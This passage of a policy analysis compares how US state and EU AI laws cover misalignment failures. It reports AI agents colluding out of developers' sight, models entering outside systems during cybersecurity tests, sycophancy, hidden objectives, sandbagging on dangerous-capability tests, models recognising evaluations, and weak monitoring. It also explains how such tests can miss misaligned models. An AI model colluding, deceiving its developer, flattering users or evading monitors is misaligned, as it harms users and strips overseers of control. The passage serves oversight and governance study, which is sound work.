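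METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows that outsiders can study internal agents. METR assessed the risk of "rogue deployment", in which agents operate without the company's knowledge or permission, at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The assessment was a pilot covering a single month, and none of the laws requires a company to take part in a similar one.

### Agents that collude

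The agents used a message board to coordinate the Hugging Face attack, which is good evidence that models can work together on something their developer never intended. None of the American laws mentions collusion. The deception clause in SB 53 could apply if the agents hid their cooperation from their developer in a way that demonstrated a greater risk of catastrophe.

That clause works less well for agents from different companies, because it covers only a model that deceives its own developer. For example, the hiring agent might rank an applicant highly in return for a quick acceptance from the applicant's AI agent. The staffing agency would see only a high score, and the other agent's developer would see only a successful application, so neither would know about the deal. A rejected applicant could ask for human review under Colorado's 2026 law, but the reviewer would be looking at one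 decision and might never examine the messages between the agents.

The EU's Code lists collusion among the tendencies that signatories must consider, though it leaves them to choose a test.

### Loyalties hidden in a model

A model has a hidden loyalty if somebody has trained it to favour a person, company or government without telling its users. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues studied a similar problem. They trained a model to seek high scores from a flawed grading system and to conceal that goal, then asked four teams to discover what was wrong with it. The three teams that succeeded had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it questions, much as a customer would.

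The state frontier laws would rarely require a company to report this kind of alignment failure. A change to a model's weights is reportable only if it is unauthorised and somebody dies or is injured. If a company's leaders order the change, it is authorised, and the model is deceiving the public rather than its developer. SB 53's narrow whistleblower rules might not protect an employee who warned the authorities about the change.

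The EU's Code is more useful because signatories must check training data for tampering and tell the AI Office how they intend the model to behave. Leaders who planted a hidden loyalty in the model would have to leave it out of that description. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers "deliberately engineered misalignment" and concludes that the risk is low, which shows that a developer can assess this danger even though SB 53 does not name it.

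### Flattery and manipulation

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had become excessively flattering. The company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledged that some testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, and that none of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release specifically measured flattery.

SB 53 would not have required a test for flattery, since flattery does not normally cause deaths. The EU bans manipulation that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. That ban would more easily cover a chatbot that talks somebody out of necessary medical treatment than one that praises bad poetry. Signatories to the Code must assess harmful manipulation of large populations. A chatbot that slightly distorts the judgement of 100 million users might qualify, but only if the company decided that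 the effect was harmful and specific to the most capable models.

Colorado's 2026 law leaves out most general chatbots. California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, requires operators to have a protocol for conversations about suicide. This protocol addresses one of the worst results of an overly agreeable chatbot, but operators do not have to test whether the model is too agreeable.

### Gradual loss of human influence

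*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of society without any AI rebelling. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do that work, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want, and each step towards that outcome may look like a sensible way to save money.

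This argument is about the future, but the first steps are visible. One of Calvin's complaints about Anthropic is that Claude now "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI development tasks. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei replied that this was ordinary business. It probably is, which is why no incident rule would catch it. The share could rise to 90 percent without anything going wrong on any particular day.

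The EU's instruments are the only ones in this comparison that are clearly broad enough to cover the problem. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to society as a whole, and the Code suggests that companies consider concentration of power. Neither requires a company to measure how much control people still have.

### Why each gap exists

| Cause | Where it appears | What it can leave out |
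|---|---|---|
| Harm threshold | Most incident clauses in SB 53 and its copies; Article 73 of the EU AI Act | Flattery, and altered weights that have hurt nobody yet |
| Single-incident rule | The definition of catastrophic risk in the three state laws | Gradual loss of influence, and small harms across millions of conversations |
| List of uses | Annex III of the EU AI Act; Colorado's laws | Collusion between purchasing agents, and most behaviour of general chatbots |
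| Computing or revenue threshold | The state frontier laws; the EU's presumption of systemic risk | Any of these failures in a smaller model, and some duties for companies with less revenue |
| Release date | The EU AI Act | Weakened oversight while a developer uses a model only for research |
| The developer's own detection | All the frontier rules | Hidden abilities, collusion and hidden loyalties |

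Legislators could remove most of these conditions by amending a few words. The reliance on developers to detect failures themselves is harder to fix, because an amendment cannot make a company notice failures that its methods miss.

A developer can miss incidents even when it searches for them. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that this scan missed a set of transcripts, which the company found in August while preparing material for METR. They contained a fourth case, from January. If that incident had met SB 53's other conditions, the 15-day reporting period would have started about seven months after it happened, because the period runs from discovery.

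A company can also overlook a missing safeguard. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. This was a failure of the company's controls. SB 53 has no category for such a failure if it injures nobody and involves no deception by a model. SB 1047 did include control failures that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

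### A map of about 1,000 documents

The laws compared here are a small sample. The MIT AI Risk Initiative and CSET have used AGORA to map the risks covered in a much larger set of governance documents. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) announced a pilot on more than 950 documents. CSET explains that the team first compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify the rest.

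An update followed in April 2026, based on the more than 1,000 documents in AGORA as of March 23. The language model rates how well each document covers each risk in MIT's taxonomy. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, a bilingual summary of the update, reports that the team reduced the scale from five levels to three (no coverage, minimal coverage and good coverage) because the shorter scale was more reliable. The team also rewrote the model's instructions to discourage overconfident ratings, according to the summary.

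The MIT AI Risk Initiative lists these as the risks that the most documents cover:

- security vulnerabilities and attacks
- governance failure
- lack of capability or robustness
- loss of privacy
- lack of transparency

The risks covered by the fewest documents are AI welfare and rights, multi-agent risks, economic and cultural devaluation, centralisation of power, and environmental harm. Of the failures described above, collusion is a multi-agent risk, and a gradual loss of human influence overlaps with the centralisation of power. MIT's taxonomy also has a category for AI that pursues its own goals against human ones, but that category appears in neither list.

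The project's researchers found that the language model tends to mark a document as covering a risk when the document merely uses governance vocabulary. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* adds that the model does not interpret "governance failure" well enough for that category's high rank to be meaningful. According to the project's latest description, a systematic validation study was still under way. Most of the documents come from the US federal government, and the state laws that matter most for frontier models are a small part of the total.

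The bottom of the list may be more reliable than the top, because a model that overestimates coverage would make neglected risks look less neglected than they are. But counting documents tells us little about duties, since a federal strategy may discuss multi-agent risks at length and require nothing of any company.

*Most AI governance doesn't govern*, a smaller survey posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, scored prominent AI policies on how they address different risks, with a 3 for provisions backed by enforcement. Alignment and control had the highest average of eight categories, at only 1.04. Just 2 percent of all scores were 3s, nearly all of them for the EU AI Act and the Digital Services Act. The post also notes that existing policy does not clearly cover monitoring for deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's goals. These scores depend on one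 project's judgement, but the statutes also show that policies often mention alignment and rarely require anyone to address it.

### Would a required assessment find misalignment?

Several of the laws rely on a developer's assessment of its own models. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is a good test of how much such an assessment can establish, because it is far more detailed than SB 53 requires. Anthropic wrote it under its own safety policy, and the misalignment section alone is more than 50 pages long.

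Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that the misalignment it knows about is unlikely to do much harm, and that severe, undetected misalignment across most situations is "very unlikely". It also relies on safeguards, but considers it only "somewhat likely" that they would prevent a catastrophe if a model did have such misalignment. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether Anthropic would have noticed the misalignment.

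One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the reasoning, in which the absence of observed misalignment counts as evidence that the risk is low. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the tests were to find misalignment if it existed.

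An invented example makes the difference clear. Suppose one model in 20 is severely misaligned, a sound model always passes, and the assessment catches a misaligned model with probability *d*. The chance that a model is misaligned even though it passed is then:

P(misaligned | pass) = 0.05 × (1 − *d*) ÷ [0.05 × (1 − *d*) + 0.95]

If the assessment catches 80 percent of misaligned models, a pass lowers the estimated chance of misalignment from 5 percent to about 1 percent. If misaligned models recognise most of the tests and the assessment catches only 10 percent of them, a pass lowers the estimate only to about 4.5 percent, so the developer learns almost nothing. None of the laws requires a developer to estimate *d*, the share of misaligned models that the assessment catches.

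METR raised a similar concern about the real report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

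This should worry anyone who relies on the same kind of assessment for future models, because the part of the argument based on capability will weaken as models improve. Anthropic had already raised its rating from "very low" in February to "low" in August.

Public experience with a model can make up for weak tests, but only after release. In March, METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 and based its confidence partly on several weeks of public use without major incidents (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic's August report also covers an internal model called Model 2, which the company has no plans to release, so public use won't supply the evidence missing from its tests.

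METR's own review was also limited. It was fairly brief, relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and needed the company's permission for publication, although Anthropic redacted nothing. METR had more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI speeds up the company's research, but the findings were no easier for the public to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR could at least disclose that the redactions existed and how much they mattered.

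An Illinois auditor might notice the same weaknesses, but will mainly check whether the company followed its framework. Anthropic could follow its framework perfectly and still use tests that its models recognise as tests.

### The case for leaving some gaps

Legislators had reasons for writing narrow definitions. Words such as "deception" and "flattery" can cover a wide range of chatbot behavior. A model that tells a nervous speaker that a dull wedding speech is lovely has flattered and arguably deceived them, but few people would want the attorney general to take action over it. Companies also need to know in advance what can get them fined, and SB 53 is already vague in places. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored it against ten principles for governing AI and found that it met the selected principles only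 partly or vaguely.

Too many reports could also hide the important ones. After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. The first stage flagged 9.2 million, about 2 percent. A closer review by Claude found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar or greater severity. An agency that received every flagged transcript would have had 2.3 million for each of those four incidents.

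Those figures are a better argument for a careful filter than for requiring an injury, because the company narrowed 9.2 million flags to four cases without needing an injury to identify them.

Cost is a stronger objection for small companies than for large ones. The teams that found the hidden objective in Marks and colleagues' study needed access to the model's weights and training data, and people who knew how to use them. The revenue threshold in the state laws spares start-ups these costs. It also exempts a small company with a dangerous model from most duties, but that may be acceptable while few such companies exist.

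Older laws cover some of the remaining harm. If a chatbot manipulates someone into a ruinous investment, that person may be able to sue. Consumer law bans deceptive claims about a product, and competition law applies when companies use agents to fix prices. California's suit against OpenAI shows that a state can use such laws without having to meet a casualty threshold.

Leaving a gap in the definitions works best for harms that somebody can notice. A user may eventually realise that a chatbot was flattering them, but no customer knows that an agent turned off a monitor inside its developer's offices. Tort law also requires an injury and someone who caused it, and a court would not recognise either in a gradual loss of influence. The case for leaving a gap is therefore reasonable for ordinary flattery but quite weak for undermined oversight.

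### Duties based on a model's tendencies

One remedy is to base legal duties on what a model tends to do. A statute could require large developers to test for a short list of tendencies, such as concealing mistakes, resisting shutdown or cooperating with other agents against instructions, and to report the results whether or not anyone was hurt. The EU's Code already has such a list, but companies set their release tiers mainly by capability. Legislators could require stricter protections for a model that repeatedly deceives its developer than for an equally capable one that does not.

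A tendency is harder to measure than a capability, and a developer could train its model to pass the published tests. To make that less likely, the law could require evidence that the tests work. The developer would plant a known flaw in a copy of the model, have a team that did not know about it run the usual assessment, and report how often the team found it. That would give regulators only a rough estimate of *d*, because researchers can plant only the flaws they think of, and a natural flaw might be harder to find.

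The same approach would help with hidden loyalties if the testers had enough access. Illinois already entitles auditors to the materials they reasonably need. An amendment could specify that these include the training data and the model's weights, examined on the company's premises, and that the audit covers the quality of the tests. Without those materials, an auditor would have roughly the same limited access as the team that failed.

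### Definitions that regulators can update

Legislators cannot keep rewriting statutes as models change, so some have let agencies fill in the details. New York has gone furthest among the three states by giving its new AI office the power to make rules. The law does not precisely define terms such as "deceptive techniques" and "loss of control", so the office could specify, for example, that a model deceives its developer when it deliberately underperforms on a test of dangerous abilities. Hiding a dangerous ability in this way would then clearly fall under the existing deception clause. The office could not remove the words "death or bodily injury", because they are in the statute.

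No California agency has a similar power over SB 53's definitions, and the European Commission cannot change the AI Act's definition of a serious incident by issuing guidelines.

Giving an agency more power has drawbacks. Frontier developers know more about their models than any regulator and would strongly influence technical definitions. Different rules in each state would also undo some of the uniformity that the copied definitions produced. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, already describes New York's law as another unique state standard, partly because of its 72-hour deadline. Congress might then be more inclined to replace all the state rules. Calvin objected, among other things, that a draft federal bill Anthropic had shared with Congress would override significant parts of state law and seemed to set a very high bar for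 blocking a dangerous model.

### Counting small harms and late discoveries

The single-incident rule is easier to amend. A statute could add up related harms from the same model over a year, so that 100,000 small frauds would count as one large loss. Legislators would have to define "related" carefully, since a popular model will be involved in many unconnected crimes. Adding up harms would do little to address a gradual loss of influence, because nobody can say which harms to add.

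Regular measurement would suit that problem better. Large developers could report what share of their research is led by AI systems, how much of that work a person reviews, and how often people overrule the system. Figures like Anthropic's 26 percent could then be compared across years and companies. California could ask for these figures in the confidential summaries on internal use, which would also protect most of what a company might want to redact.

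To address incidents that are discovered late, the law could require developers to keep transcripts of internal agents for a fixed period and search them regularly. It could also start the reporting period when a company should have noticed an incident, if that is earlier than when it did. New York takes a step in that direction by starting the period once a company has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident occurred, but it does not require companies to collect those facts. A strict rule might punish the companies that search hardest, because they will find the most old incidents. Reducing the penalty for companies that find and report an incident themselves would give them less reason to stop looking.
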